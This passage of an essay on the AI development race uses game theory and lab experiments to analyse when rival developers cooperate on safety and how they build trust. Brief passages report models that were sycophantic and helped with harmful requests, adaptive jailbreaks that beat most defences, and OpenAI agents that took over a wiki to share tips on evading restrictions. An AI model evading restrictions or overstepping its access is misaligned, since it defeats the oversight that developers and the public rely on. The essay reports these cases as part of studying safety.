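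Gan also finds that extra competitors make each company race harder. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar result with a different model, in which splitting the same total resources among more firms moves some of those resources from safety to speed. Above a certain market size, firms race towards a system even though they expect to be worse off once someone builds it. This result is close to the extreme case that Askell and colleagues raise as a possibility in a footnote.

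### Evidence from people and companies

People may not behave like the players in these models. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had volunteers play a race much like the one in Han and colleagues' model. In each round, each player in a pair chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. The game lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20% chance of being the last. Every unsafe choice raised the player's risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

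The researchers' preregistered predictions failed. People in the 90% group chose unsafe development about as often as people in the 60% group, and players' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices.

In an exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 people, the odds of an unsafe choice were a little under twice as high if the opponent had just made one. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks than players who were ahead. The paper's title emphasises this second finding, although the statistical support for it is weaker and depends on which other factors the analysis includes.

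A race to the bottom depends on how players respond to an opponent's unsafe choice, so it is useful to see that response in real behaviour. But the researchers found it after their planned tests had failed, so someone should repeat the experiment with this response as the prediction. Companies also differ from volunteers playing for small sums, because they have lawyers, safety staff and reputations to protect, as well as investors who may be impatient.

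Direct evidence from companies is harder to get, because they rarely announce that they have tested less. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given its staff and outside testers only days to evaluate its latest models, compared with months for earlier models. People familiar with the process linked the change to pressure to release quickly and keep up with competitors. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation.

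The report is better evidence for the 2019 argument than an ordinary story about a careless release would be, because it covers motive as well as behaviour. The critics were anonymous, however, and shorter tests aren't necessarily worse. The report also describes the kind of cut that the argument predicts. A tester of GPT-4, an earlier model, told the newspaper that testers discovered some of its dangerous abilities only two months into testing. An evaluation lasting a few days could easily miss such abilities, and customers wouldn't notice the difference at release.

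### Whether talk of a race helps to create one

If expectations can start a race, people who keep announcing one may help cause it. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh raised this objection in 2018, warning that the language of an AI race could undermine cooperation on safety whether or not a race was under way. In 2025, Ó hÉigeartaigh described the supposed race between the United States and China as a dangerous fiction.

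Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, make a similar case about American policy. They point out that President Trump began his term by rescinding an order that had required basic safety reporting from AI companies. Six months later the White House published an action plan, "Winning the Race", which called for removing barriers to innovation. The idea of a race with China can weaken the outside pressure on companies, whatever China is doing.

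Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with the Cold War missile race. In the late 1950s the Soviet leadership boasted about its long-range missiles, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. In response, the United States built missiles as fast as it could. By 1961 it had 40 and had discovered that the Soviet Union had four. The United States kept building even though the Air Force's belief had proved false, and by 1965 it had over a thousand missiles.

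This objection applies to Askell and colleagues' paper, since it describes how AI companies might race. They reply that people can describe the danger accurately without exaggerating it. They want developers to correct the belief that their interests conflict more than they do, and the habit of judging success only by comparison with rivals. They also recommend spreading the case for cooperation, which would be difficult without mentioning what happens when companies don't cooperate.

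The strength of this reply depends on what is driving the race. If companies cut their testing only because they expect others to, careless talk can do damage that accurate talk can partly repair. But talk would not change what the two teams do in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. They know each other's capabilities exactly, and the follower would cut its safety even if everyone had always described the contest in friendly terms.

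## When cooperating is rational: the payoff table and the five factors

Whether better information about a rival can stop a race to the bottom depends on what a company would gain by cutting its safety work while the rival stayed careful. Askell and colleagues analyse this with a payoff table for two companies, each of which either cooperates or defects. The letters in the table are one company's payoffs, which include anything that company cares about.

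| | Rival cooperates | Rival defects |
|---|---|---|
| Company cooperates | a | b |
| Company defects | c | d |

A company that is careful alone gets b, and a company that cuts corners while its rival is careful gets c. Each company has to choose without knowing what its rival will do, so let p be the probability it gives to the rival cooperating. On average, cooperating is worth pa + (1 − p)b and defecting is worth pc + (1 − p)d. Askell and colleagues assume that a rational company cooperates when the first amount is larger. Two companies have a collective action problem if neither meets this condition even though both prefer a to d.

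### The trust threshold

Suppose that a is larger than c, and d is larger than b. The company then does best to match its rival, and cooperating is rational if

p(a − c) > (1 − p)(d − b).

The left side is what the company gains by cooperating with a careful rival, weighted by how likely the rival is to be careful. The right side is what it loses by cooperating with a careless one, weighted in the same way. Solving for p gives

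p > (d − b) / ((a − c) + (d − b)).

The amount on the right is the trust threshold. If the company's trust in its rival is above it, the company should cooperate.

Let a = 8, b = 0, c = 6 and d = 4. The threshold is 4 / (2 + 4), or two-thirds. A company that thinks its rival is 60% likely to cooperate expects 4.8 from cooperating and 5.2 from defecting, so it defects. If the rival reasons the same way, each gets 4 instead of 8. At 70% the company expects 5.6 from cooperating and 5.4 from defecting, so it cooperates.

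Game theorists call this pattern a stag hunt, after a story about two hunters. They can catch a stag together, or each can catch a hare alone, but a hunter who waits for the stag while the other chases a hare gets nothing. Each hunter does best by doing what he expects the other to do, so both will hunt the stag if they trust each other and chase hares if they don't.

### The five factors

The five factors that Askell and colleagues say favour cooperation correspond to p and the four payoffs. The table below lists one measure they discuss for each factor and shows what happens to the two-thirds threshold if the measure changes a payoff by 2.

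| Factor | Change | Example of a lever | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| High Trust | p rises | Letting outsiders visit the laboratory | Still 2/3, but easier to reach |
| Shared Upside | a rises to 10 | Joint projects in fields such as health | 1/2 |
| Low Exposure | b rises to 2 | Shared solutions to safety problems, which make care cheaper | 1/2 |
| Low Advantage | c falls to 4 | Liability for harm done by rushing ahead | 1/2 |
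| Shared Downside | d falls to 2 | Evidence of how much all would lose if all were careless | 1/2 |

Most real measures change more than one payoff. If customers pay 2 more for a safe system whatever the rival sells, both a and b rise and the threshold drops to one-third. A fine of 2 for carelessness lowers both c and d, which also brings the threshold to one-third. Liability usually lowers both c and d, because a careless company can be sued whether or not its rival was careless.

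A rule that binds both companies helps in a second way. Each company knows that the fine also gives its rival a better reason to cooperate, so its trust in the rival should rise while its own threshold falls. Askell and colleagues stress this link between trust and incentives, which means that a measure can work even if neither company thinks better of the other's motives.

The best payoff to change depends on how much the companies already trust each other. A change to a or c matters only if the rival cooperates, and a change to b or d matters only if it defects. When trust is 20%, adding 2 to b raises the expected advantage of cooperating by 1.6, while adding 2 to a raises it by only 0.4. Companies that deeply distrust each other should therefore probably begin by reducing what a company loses by being careful alone. If b rose to 4 in the example, cooperating would be at least as good as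 defecting whatever the rival did, which no increase in a could achieve.

Shared Downside is an odd factor to aim for, because it encourages cooperation by making mutual defection worse. If d falls from 4 to 2 but trust is only 40%, both companies still defect, and each gets 2 instead of 4. Evidence about an existing danger avoids this drawback, because it changes the companies' estimate of d without changing the real outcome.

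The factors also interact when companies disagree about risk. Suppose one company has the payoffs in the example, but its rival thinks the danger is exaggerated and so values getting ahead by cutting corners at 9. Since 9 is more than the 8 it would get from mutual cooperation, the rival will defect whatever it expects the first company to do. The first company can work this out, so it defects too, although it would have cooperated with a company like itself. Askell and colleagues add that a cautious company may also expect more harm if an incautious one gets ahead, which lowers b. A close race makes matters worse by raising c.

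Sometimes cooperation would create more value in total but leave one company worse off. For example, a leading company might get 10 from mutual cooperation and 4 from mutual defection, while a company further behind would get 5 from mutual cooperation and 6 from mutual defection. The second company has no reason to agree. But if the leader paid it 2 for cooperating, the leader would get 8 and the second company 7, so both would do better than under mutual defection. Askell and colleagues mention this kind of redistribution in a footnote.

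They also argue that companies should be willing to pay for arrangements that make cooperation more likely. In the main example, moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation is worth 4 to each company. An inspection scheme that made this 25 percentage points more likely would be worth up to 1 to each, but each would prefer the other to pay for it.

A footnote in the paper reverses Low Exposure and Low Advantage. It states that a company's incentive to cooperate grows as c rises and as b falls, which would mean that a bigger reward for cheating encourages cooperation. The main text and the formula in the previous footnote are correct, so the error is confined to this footnote. It may come from a second flaw, which is that the paper's letters refer to cells of the table, so b and c swap meanings for the second company.

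The other flaw matters slightly more. Askell and colleagues include each outcome's likelihood in its "expected value", but the test for cooperating already multiplies each payoff by its probability. Taken literally, this counts the probability twice. It is cleaner to use the four payoffs only for how good or bad the outcomes are, and p for their likelihood.

### When more trust does not help

The trust threshold exists only if a is larger than c. In a prisoner's dilemma, c is larger than a and d is larger than b, so defecting has the higher payoff whatever the other player does, although both players prefer a to d. For example, if a = 3, b = 0, c = 5 and d = 1, the expected payoff is 3p for cooperating and 5p + (1 − p) for defecting, so cooperating falls short by 1 + p. This shortfall grows with trust, from 1 when a company is certain that its rival will defect to 2 when it is certain that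 its rival will cooperate.

More trust increases the incentive to cooperate only when a + d is larger than b + c. Stag hunts always meet this condition, while anti-coordination games, in which each player does best by doing the opposite of the other, never do. Only some prisoner's dilemmas meet it, and even in those, more trust reduces the advantage of defecting but can't eliminate it. Askell and colleagues overlook the prisoner's dilemmas that don't meet it when they state that more trust increases the incentive to cooperate in all games except anti-coordination games.

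The payoffs therefore have to change before trust can help. A penalty that lowered c from 5 to 2, or a reward that raised a from 3 to 6, would turn the prisoner's dilemma above into a stag hunt with a threshold of one-half. Askell and colleagues recognise in another footnote that the prisoner's dilemma is the harder problem. They write that anything that solves it would also solve a stag hunt, but the reverse isn't true.

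Lowering d is riskier here. If the companies learned that mutual carelessness was much worse than they had thought, and d fell from 1 to −1, the game would become an anti-coordination game. The best-known example is chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. With d at −1, a company would cooperate only if it thought its rival was less than one-third likely to do so. Each company would therefore have a reason to look reckless first, so that its rival would be careful. Vivid warnings about a shared catastrophe might encourage brinkmanship between companies that still had a strong reason to get ahead.

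Which game AI companies are playing therefore matters a good deal, and Askell and colleagues are not quite consistent about it. They describe the race to the bottom as having a single equilibrium, in which the companies lose much or all of what they could have gained by coordinating. That fits a prisoner's dilemma, whereas a stag hunt has another equilibrium in which both players cooperate. But their emphasis on building trust and correcting mistaken beliefs suits a stag hunt much better. Their loose definition of a collective action problem covers both games.

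The answer may depend on the activity. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark that presents AI risks as games, treats races to build more capable systems as prisoner's dilemmas, the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt, and brinkmanship as chicken. In one scenario, a defence minister negotiates limits on autonomous weapons with a rival state. The minister's best outcome is to press ahead while the rival keeps to the limits, which makes the scenario a prisoner's dilemma. These labels rest on judgement rather than measured payoffs, but the distinction is sensible. A company may be happy to use a common safety test if its rivals do, because it would gain little by being the only one to refuse. It is less likely to be willing to delay a release, even if its rivals do, when the first company to market could win most of the customers.

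### Repeated play

AI companies meet the same rivals many times, which can make cooperation rational even in a prisoner's dilemma. A company that can respond to its rival's behaviour has to estimate how likely the rival is to cooperate in response to cooperation, and how likely it is to defect in response to defection. If both probabilities are 90%, the payoffs above give cooperating an expected payoff of 0.9 × 3, or 2.7, and defecting one of 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1, or 1.4. Cooperating does better here because the rival's care depends on the company's own. If the company were confident that the rival would be careful regardless, cheating would be more attractive.

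A rival has a reason to behave in this conditional way if it expects to keep playing. Let w be the weight a company gives to the next round compared with the present one. Suppose each company cooperates until the other defects, and then defects for ever. A company that always cooperates gets a in every round, for a total of a / (1 − w). A company that defects gets c once and d from then on, for a total of c + wd / (1 − w). Cooperating is at least as good if

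w ≥ (c − a) / (c − d).

With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs, the company must give the next round a weight of at least (5 − 3) / (5 − 1), or one-half, for cooperation to be rational. At a weight of 0.9, cooperation is worth 30 and defection 14.

Repetition does not remove the need for trust, because the rival may be planning to defect from the start. But it turns the prisoner's dilemma into something like a stag hunt, as Askell and colleagues point out. At a weight of 0.9, the choice between permanent retaliation and constant defection has these payoffs:

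| | Rival cooperates until betrayed | Rival always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Company cooperates until betrayed | 30 | 9 |
| Company always defects | 14 | 10 |

The trust threshold is now 1 / (16 + 1), or about 6%. The company risks losing 1 to gain 16, so it should try cooperating even with a rival it thinks will probably defect. Askell and colleagues conclude that their one-round table makes races to the bottom look harder to solve than they are.

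This reassurance can fail if the game might suddenly end. Suppose the company still gives the next round a weight of 0.9, but in each round there is a 50% chance that someone makes a breakthrough and wins for good. Nobody can reward or punish the winner after that, so the effective weight is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, which is below one-half, and cooperation fails. The calculation ignores the possibility that cutting corners makes a company more likely to win, which would make cooperation even harder to sustain.

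Askell and colleagues worry about sudden progress partly for this reason. If one system could put its developer many years ahead, responsible development would be closer to a game played once, and companies would have less reason to cooperate. How sudden progress must be to end cooperation depends on the temptation to defect. In the example, cooperation survives as long as the chance of a final breakthrough in each round is below about 44%. If c were 9 instead of 5, a 17% chance would be enough to end it.

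The length of a round also matters, and it depends on how long a rival takes to notice cheating and respond. Suppose a company gives next year 70% of the weight it gives this year. If its rival would take a year to respond, the next round has a weight of 0.7, and the company should cooperate. If the rival would take two years, the weight falls to 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and the company would do better by cheating.

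Fudenberg and Koh obtain a similar result with a fuller model, in which two firms choose how fast to develop AI. When each firm can see the other's progress immediately and the danger is not too high, the threat of racing forever sustains a safe pace if and only if both firms would do at least as well by keeping to that pace forever as by racing forever. The extra profit from cheating doesn't affect this condition because the rival responds before the cheater can benefit. If firms can hide their progress for a while, that profit matters again. At intermediate levels of danger, firms can't sustain a safe pace if progress stays hidden for longer than some maximum delay. At high levels, there is no maximum because the danger is enough to deter a firm from racing.

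A threat works only if the company making it would carry it out. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma it would, because defecting is the best reply to a rival that always defects. But a company that retaliates by testing its own systems less also endangers people outside both companies. Its safety staff might refuse to do this, and a company that cares about the public might not want to. That would make its threat less effective against a rival that didn't share its scruples.

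### What people do in the laboratory

Economists have tested these ideas with people playing for money. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, had 266 students play repeated prisoner's dilemmas. After each round, a computer randomly determined whether the game continued, with either a 50% or a 75% chance that it would. A player who defected against a cooperator earned 50 points, and the cooperator earned 12. If both defected, each earned 25. If both cooperated, each earned 32, 40 or 48, depending on the group. Each student played between 23 and 77 games, changing partners at random after each game.

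The table below shows how often students cooperated in the first round of a game. The trust threshold applies to the choice between permanent retaliation and constant defection.

| Payoff for mutual cooperation | Chance of another round | Trust threshold | Students cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 50% | None: cooperating never pays | 10% |
| 32 | 75% | 81% | 26% |
| 40 | 50% | 72% | 19% |
| 48 | 50% | 38% | 39% |
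| 40 | 75% | 27% | 61% |
| 48 | 75% | 16% | 85% |

Cooperation was higher at lower thresholds in all but one case. With experience, people learned to cooperate only when the payoffs were favourable. In the first group, where players could not gain by cooperating, cooperation fell from 29% in the earliest games to under 6% in later ones. In the three groups with thresholds below one-half, it rose from 47% to 71%.

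Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, later combined data from 15 papers, covering 2,415 people and more than 157,000 choices. By the seventh game, 14% of people cooperated in the first round when theory ruled out lasting cooperation, and 49% did when theory allowed it. Where the trust threshold was one-half or lower, 56% cooperated in the first round, rising to 63% by the fifteenth game. Even under conditions that favour cooperation, a large minority may start by defecting.

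The survey also supports Askell and colleagues' attention to Low Exposure. The condition for permanent retaliation to work leaves out b, the payoff for cooperating alone, because nobody cooperates alone if the threat succeeds. But people react to b. In one experiment, b was extremely low and the trust threshold was 80%. Very few people cooperated, even though the chance of another round was high enough to sustain cooperation. In another, with a threshold of about 5%, most people cooperated.

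These results are reasonably good evidence for the general approach, since they come from many laboratories and the payoffs had the effects that the trust threshold implies. They are weaker evidence of how often companies would cooperate, because the students were anonymous and knew the exact payoffs, while companies can talk to each other but have to guess what their rivals want. The results still count against assuming that companies will cooperate merely because they could all gain from it.

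### Trust spirals and forgiveness

A rise or fall in trust can reinforce itself. In a stag hunt, a company that trusts its rival more is more likely to cooperate. If it shows this trust, the rival has more reason to expect cooperation, so the rival's trust should rise too. Askell and colleagues call for companies to start these positive spirals and avoid negative ones, which work the same way.

When trust is close to the threshold for cooperating, a small event can start a spiral of defection. Suppose companies A and B each have a threshold of two-thirds and 70% trust in the other, so both cooperate. Then a newspaper reports that A has shortened its tests, and B's trust falls to 60%. B defects, although the report may have been wrong. A sees a real defection and stops trusting B. If trust had started at 95%, the same report might have done no lasting harm.

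The laboratory evidence is consistent with such spirals. In the combined data, people whose previous partner had started by cooperating were 12 percentage points more likely to cooperate at the start of their next game, which was usually with someone else. In the AI race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, players who chose unsafe development in the first round tended to choose it more often later. That might be a spiral, or some people might simply be more willing to cut corners. The statistical support also weakened once the analysis included more details of the race.

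In a prisoner's dilemma played once, the spiral of trust can't start, because trust doesn't make anyone cooperate. In an anti-coordination game, showing more trust backfires because it gives a company's rival a reason to expect defection. Gestures of trust are therefore most useful once the payoffs, or the prospect of playing again, have made cooperation worthwhile.

Permanent retaliation is a dangerous way to protect cooperation if companies can misread each other, because a single mistake ends cooperation for good. If there is a 5% chance in each round that one of them mistakes an honest delay or accident for defection, they have only a 36% chance of getting through 20 rounds without such a mistake.

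Tit for tat is a milder strategy. A player using it cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Cooperation can resume after a defection, but if both players use tit for tat and one defects by accident, they then take turns retaliating. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs, each gets 5 and 0 in alternate rounds, an average of 2.5 instead of the 3 they would get by cooperating. If either player overlooked one defection, both would return to 3 at once.

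This is why Askell and colleagues think some forgiveness can be valuable. It can stop an error or an unusual lapse from starting a spiral, and help companies get out of one. But a company that forgives everything gives its rival no reason to cooperate. Even overlooking one defection in every few rounds could hurt the company if the rival noticed the pattern.

People seem to become more forgiving when a defection might be an accident. In an experiment by Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber that Dal Bó and Fréchette describe, the computer reversed each player's choice one time in eight, so players couldn't be sure whether a defection was intended. Many people still cooperated, and strategies that waited before retaliating or returned to cooperation afterwards accounted for about 74% of play, compared with 47% without these errors. For AI companies, the equivalent would be to ask for an explanation,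 or wait for a second breach, before treating an apparent lapse in safety as defection.

### What the simplifications hide

The table has only two options, a simplification that Askell and colleagues acknowledge but that can still mislead. Real companies can cut their testing by a week, then another, without ever taking a step that obviously counts as defection. Each cut may be too small to justify retaliation, yet together they may leave very little testing. The table therefore makes cooperation look easier to protect than it is. On the other hand, it also leaves out that companies can build cooperation in small steps, so that neither risks much at any stage.

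Threats and fines also won't deter a company that defects without realising it. If its rival retaliates, the company may see this as an unprovoked attack. In such cases, better knowledge of the risks may help more than stronger incentives.

Real companies can also misunderstand each other. They could honestly disagree about what an agreement to test "adequately" requires, so each might think that it was cooperating and that the other had cheated. Askell and colleagues note that without a clear line between keeping and breaking an agreement, companies have nothing definite to respond to.

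The table has another limitation, which the 2019 paper doesn't discuss. It takes p as given and doesn't explain where a company's trust comes from. In a stag hunt, each company's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do, so shared expectations of cooperation or of defection can both prove correct. The payoffs alone don't determine which happens. Fudenberg and Koh class the paper with work that analyses AI competition without a formal model, which is fair. The table shows what would make cooperation more attractive, but it can't predict whether companies will cooperate.

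The payoff table also has only two companies. Suppose a company has five rivals, each 90% likely to cooperate independently of the others, and a single defector is enough to spoil the benefits. With one such rival, the company would cooperate, because 90% is above the two-thirds threshold in the earlier example. With five, the chance that they all cooperate is about 59%, which is below the threshold. Askell and colleagues leave the effect of the number of developers to later research.

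## Building trust: shared beliefs, joint research and openness

The payoff table shows how much trust two companies need before it makes sense for them to cooperate, but not how they could build it. Three of the four proposals at the end of the paper are mainly about building that trust. Companies could correct false beliefs about AI development, do research together, and let outsiders see more of their work. Askell and colleagues chose measures that should clearly help with at least one of the five factors and are unlikely to harm the others much.

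### Accurate beliefs and common knowledge

One belief they want to correct is that success means doing better than a rival. This belief can make a solvable problem insoluble. In the stag hunt used earlier, a company gets 8 if both companies are careful, 4 if both are careless, 6 if only its rival is careful and 0 if only it is careful itself. Suppose each company cares only about the gap between its own payoff and its rival's. Mutual care and mutual carelessness are then both worth 0, being careless alone is worth 6, and being careful alone is worth −6. Each company now does better by being careless whatever its rival does, so trusting the rival to be careful no longer gives it a reason to be careful too.

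Other corrections to a company's beliefs change a single expected payoff. Evidence of the dangers lowers the payoff it expects if all developers are careless, and evidence of the benefits raises the payoff it expects if all are careful. Askell and colleagues give the example of researchers who exposed bias in criminal justice software, which made more of the field aware of the harm careless development can do. Correcting beliefs works best if the truth is encouraging, because accurate beliefs about a rival that plans to cut corners will reduce trust.

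*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* adds that common knowledge of a shared concern can be critical for starting cooperation, but it doesn't define the term. A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Two companies can share a concern without having common knowledge of it. Suppose A and B each want to be careful, but only if they are at least two-thirds confident that the other will be. If each thinks there is a 40% chance that the other is a reckless company that would always cut corners, neither can be more than 60% confident, so both cut corners.

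Now suppose a mutual acquaintance tells A in confidence that B isn't reckless, and tells B the same about A. Neither company now doubts the other's character, but A doesn't know that B has heard anything. As far as A can tell, B still has at most 60% trust and will cut corners, so A does too. B reasons in the same way. If the acquaintance then tells each company about the conversation with the other, the doubt moves up a level, because A still can't tell whether B knows that A's worries have gone. An announcement in front of both would remove these doubts at once, because each would see the other hear it.

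Researchers had already made public statements about cooperation by 2019. The Asilomar AI Principles, which the Future of Life Institute published in 2017, call on teams to cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. Askell and colleagues thought such statements could make people's expectations of each other more stable, though they admitted that the commitments were still abstract.

### The employees' statement of July 2026

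On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a more pointed statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Its website lists 1,171 signatories, while Nolan (2026) reports over 1,200 in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The signatories write that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then improve faster than people can understand or control it. Each company and country faces intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody can yet deliberately slow the whole field. The signatories therefore ask the US government to back international work on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" as AI takes over more of its own development.

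Amodei signed the statement, along with the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and the head of AI safety and alignment at Google. Jack Clark, who had co-written OpenAI's 2019 post, also signed. John Schulman, chief scientist of another AI company, Thinking Machines, said the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms".

The statement probably helped build trust. A researcher at OpenAI could now see that senior people at Anthropic, Google and Meta shared the worry, and that those people could see the same about OpenAI. The statement is also some of the best evidence so far that many developers would prefer more safety than competition allows, a premise that in 2019 Askell and colleagues could only say they believed.

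The signatories didn't call on any company to slow down at that point, and Nolan describes their language as careful and slightly vague. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they did not want a pause. They signed as employees, so even a chief scientist's signature doesn't commit a company to anything.

A public promise to be careful would have been weak evidence of a company's intentions, because a company that planned to cut corners would make it as readily as an honest one. In the stag hunt, a company that cuts corners gets 6 if its rival is careful and only 4 if it isn't, so it benefits from making its rival expect care. The game theorist Robert Aumann made this point about stag hunts in 1990. The July request is a little more informative than such a promise, because the tools it calls for could one day restrain the signatories' own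 employers.

About six weeks later, Amodei published a plan for slowing AI development that borrowed the statement's name. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two other reasons for the change of mind: the speed at which AI was now improving AI, and the Hugging Face breach. The statement may have made such a plan easier to propose, but it is hard to show that it had any further effect.

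### Research between rivals

Askell and colleagues expected joint research to affect several of the factors. If companies share the solution to a safety problem, each needs less effort to be careful. This reduces both what a careful company loses to careless rivals and what a careless one gains by skipping the work. Joint research also lets companies see what the others are doing, which can build trust, and joint projects in fields such as health give them something to gain from each other. The paper also suggests common benchmarks, shared data for safety research, methods for proving mathematically what a system will do, and defences against faked audio and video.

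Companies did little of this in 2019, and the paper gives several reasons. Managers may not want to publish valuable results early, or at all. Research is often tied to product plans and a company's own code. Examining a dangerous system together can create security risks, and distance and language differences make international projects harder. Competitors must also avoid breaking antitrust law.

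In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic worked together in a way that avoided most of these obstacles. Each ran its own safety tests on models the other had already released, so neither had to share its code or training methods. They used the standard developer APIs and relaxed some safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. Both published their results on 27 August.

Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, which reason at length before they answer, behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's own models overall. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help simulated users with harmful requests, such as making drugs or planning attacks. Every model except o3 was sometimes too eager to please the user. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were good at following a developer's instructions when a user's conflicted with them, but weaker than o3 and o4-mini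 at resisting jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to break its safety rules. On difficult factual questions, the Claude models made few errors because they declined to answer up to 70% of the time, while OpenAI's models answered more often and made more errors.

Each company therefore published results in which its rival did better than it on something. That is more convincing than a signature, because a company that cared only about appearances would have had good reason to refuse. But the tests covered models already on sale, so they could reveal faults without showing how much care a developer had taken before release. Each company had also designed its tests with its own models in mind, which makes close comparisons unreliable. By the time the results appeared, OpenAI had released a newer model, GPT-5.

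The two companies remained competitors. Soon after the tests, Anthropic cut off a different OpenAI team's access to Claude, alleging that OpenAI had broken a rule against using Claude to improve competing products. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, told TechCrunch that the two events were unrelated. If so, the episode fits the mixture of cooperation and competition described in the 2019 paper.

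In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities published *The Attacker Moves Second*, a study of 12 defences against jailbreaks and similar attacks. The developers of most of these defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, they got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time. Any company can use this result, which could stop several from relying on defences that don't work.

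Companies also share warnings. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. If one company discovers a new way to misuse a model, the others can protect their own models before they suffer the same attack.

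Because the exchange is private, outsiders can't easily judge how well it works. Any such scheme also depends on companies reporting embarrassing incidents, which they don't always disclose publicly. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reports that OpenAI kept quiet about an episode before the Hugging Face breach, in which its agents took over a German programming wiki. The agents made more than 15,000 edits and used the wiki to share tips on evading restrictions. Outside researchers discovered the episode.

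### Openness in small steps

Companies could also let others check what they do. Askell and colleagues argue that users need information to choose between systems, governments need it to oversee dangerous ones, and companies need it to check whether rivals follow shared norms. They compare this to autonomous weapons, where some parties have cited the difficulty of monitoring as a reason not to accept strict rules.

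Askell and colleagues reject full transparency, which they consider neither necessary nor sufficient for accountability. A company should not release private data or systems that people could easily misuse, and it may have good reason to protect code closely tied to the rest of its business. They suggest more limited kinds of openness, in which a company might explain how it decides what to release, admit visitors to its laboratory, and pay outsiders who find faults.

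"The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development" argues that openness works best if companies increase it gradually and in response to each other. Suppose two companies consider showing each other how they test their models. Each would lose 6 by revealing its methods and gain 10 by learning the other's. If they agree to exchange everything at once, a company that learns the other's methods without revealing its own gains 10 instead of 4, and the other company loses 6.

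If the two companies divide the exchange into ten equal steps, cheating at one step saves a company only 0.6. If a company cheats at the first step and its rival then stops cooperating, the cheater gives up a gain of 0.4 in each of the nine remaining steps, or 3.6 in all. The honest company loses 0.6 rather than the 6 it would have lost in a single exchange. Cheating becomes tempting again near the end, when there is little left to lose, so the arrangement is safer without a fixed last step.

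OpenAI's release of GPT-2 was the paper's main example of careful publication. In February 2019 OpenAI announced the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. It released only a version with 124 million because it feared people would use the full model to produce spam and fake news. It released versions with 355 million parameters in May and 774 million in August, and the full model in November. Meanwhile, it shared larger versions with selected researchers. Askell and colleagues hoped experiments like this would make it less risky for organisations to study sensitive systems together.

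The delay gave people time to collect evidence. Researchers at Cornell found that readers rated the full model's text at 6.9 out of 10 for credibility, only slightly above the 6.7 for the 774-million-parameter version. OpenAI reported in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. But its restraint had kept a model of that size from the public only until August, when two recent computer science graduates released their own copy, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing.

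OpenAI had been open about its reasons for withholding the model, but some critics suspected that it was exaggerating the danger for publicity. Most outsiders could not check whether this was true without access to the model.

### Making claims checkable

Brundage and 58 co-authors took up this difficulty in April 2020 in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*. Askell, Hadfield and Clark were among them, so everyone who wrote the 2019 paper or post also worked on this one. They wanted developers to make verifiable claims, which other people can test against evidence. For example, "An outside team spent 200 hours trying to make this model help with a cyberattack, and here are its results" is much easier to test than "We take safety seriously."

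They recommended ten ways of producing such evidence. Some involve institutions, such as outside auditors, a shared record of accidents, and rewards for people who find bias or safety faults. Others are technical, such as logs of how a company built a system and precise measurements of the computing power it used. Auditors are especially useful when secrecy is a problem, because a developer can show them confidential material and they can tell the public whether the developer's claims are accurate, much as accountants do with a company's books.

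Co-author Elizabeth Barnes later founded METR, a non-profit that evaluates the most advanced AI models. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4, but such testing has often depended heavily on the developer's permission. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI provided a version with fewer safeguards and let METR read the model's unedited reasoning, but OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published.

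### Evaluators inside the companies

An outsider who tests a finished model learns little about how the company trained it or what the company uses it for internally. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) argue in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that many risks depend on these things. They recommend embedded assessments, in which independent evaluators have access to a company's systems, staff and documents much as its employees do. They say the assessments should be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every three months.

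On 12 September 2026, Amodei promised to admit evaluators to Anthropic along these lines. They would have permanent access and, Nolan reports, the right to publish without Anthropic's editorial control. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, and calls them the key to verifying any promise to slow down. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge the same day.

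Such evaluators can build more trust when they see more. Suppose a company has 60% trust in its rival but needs two-thirds. A thorough evaluator would give a good report to 90% of careful companies and only 30% of careless ones, so a good report would raise the company's trust to about 82%. If the evaluator saw less and gave good reports to 70% of careless companies as well as 90% of careful ones, a good report would raise trust only to about 66%, just below the threshold.

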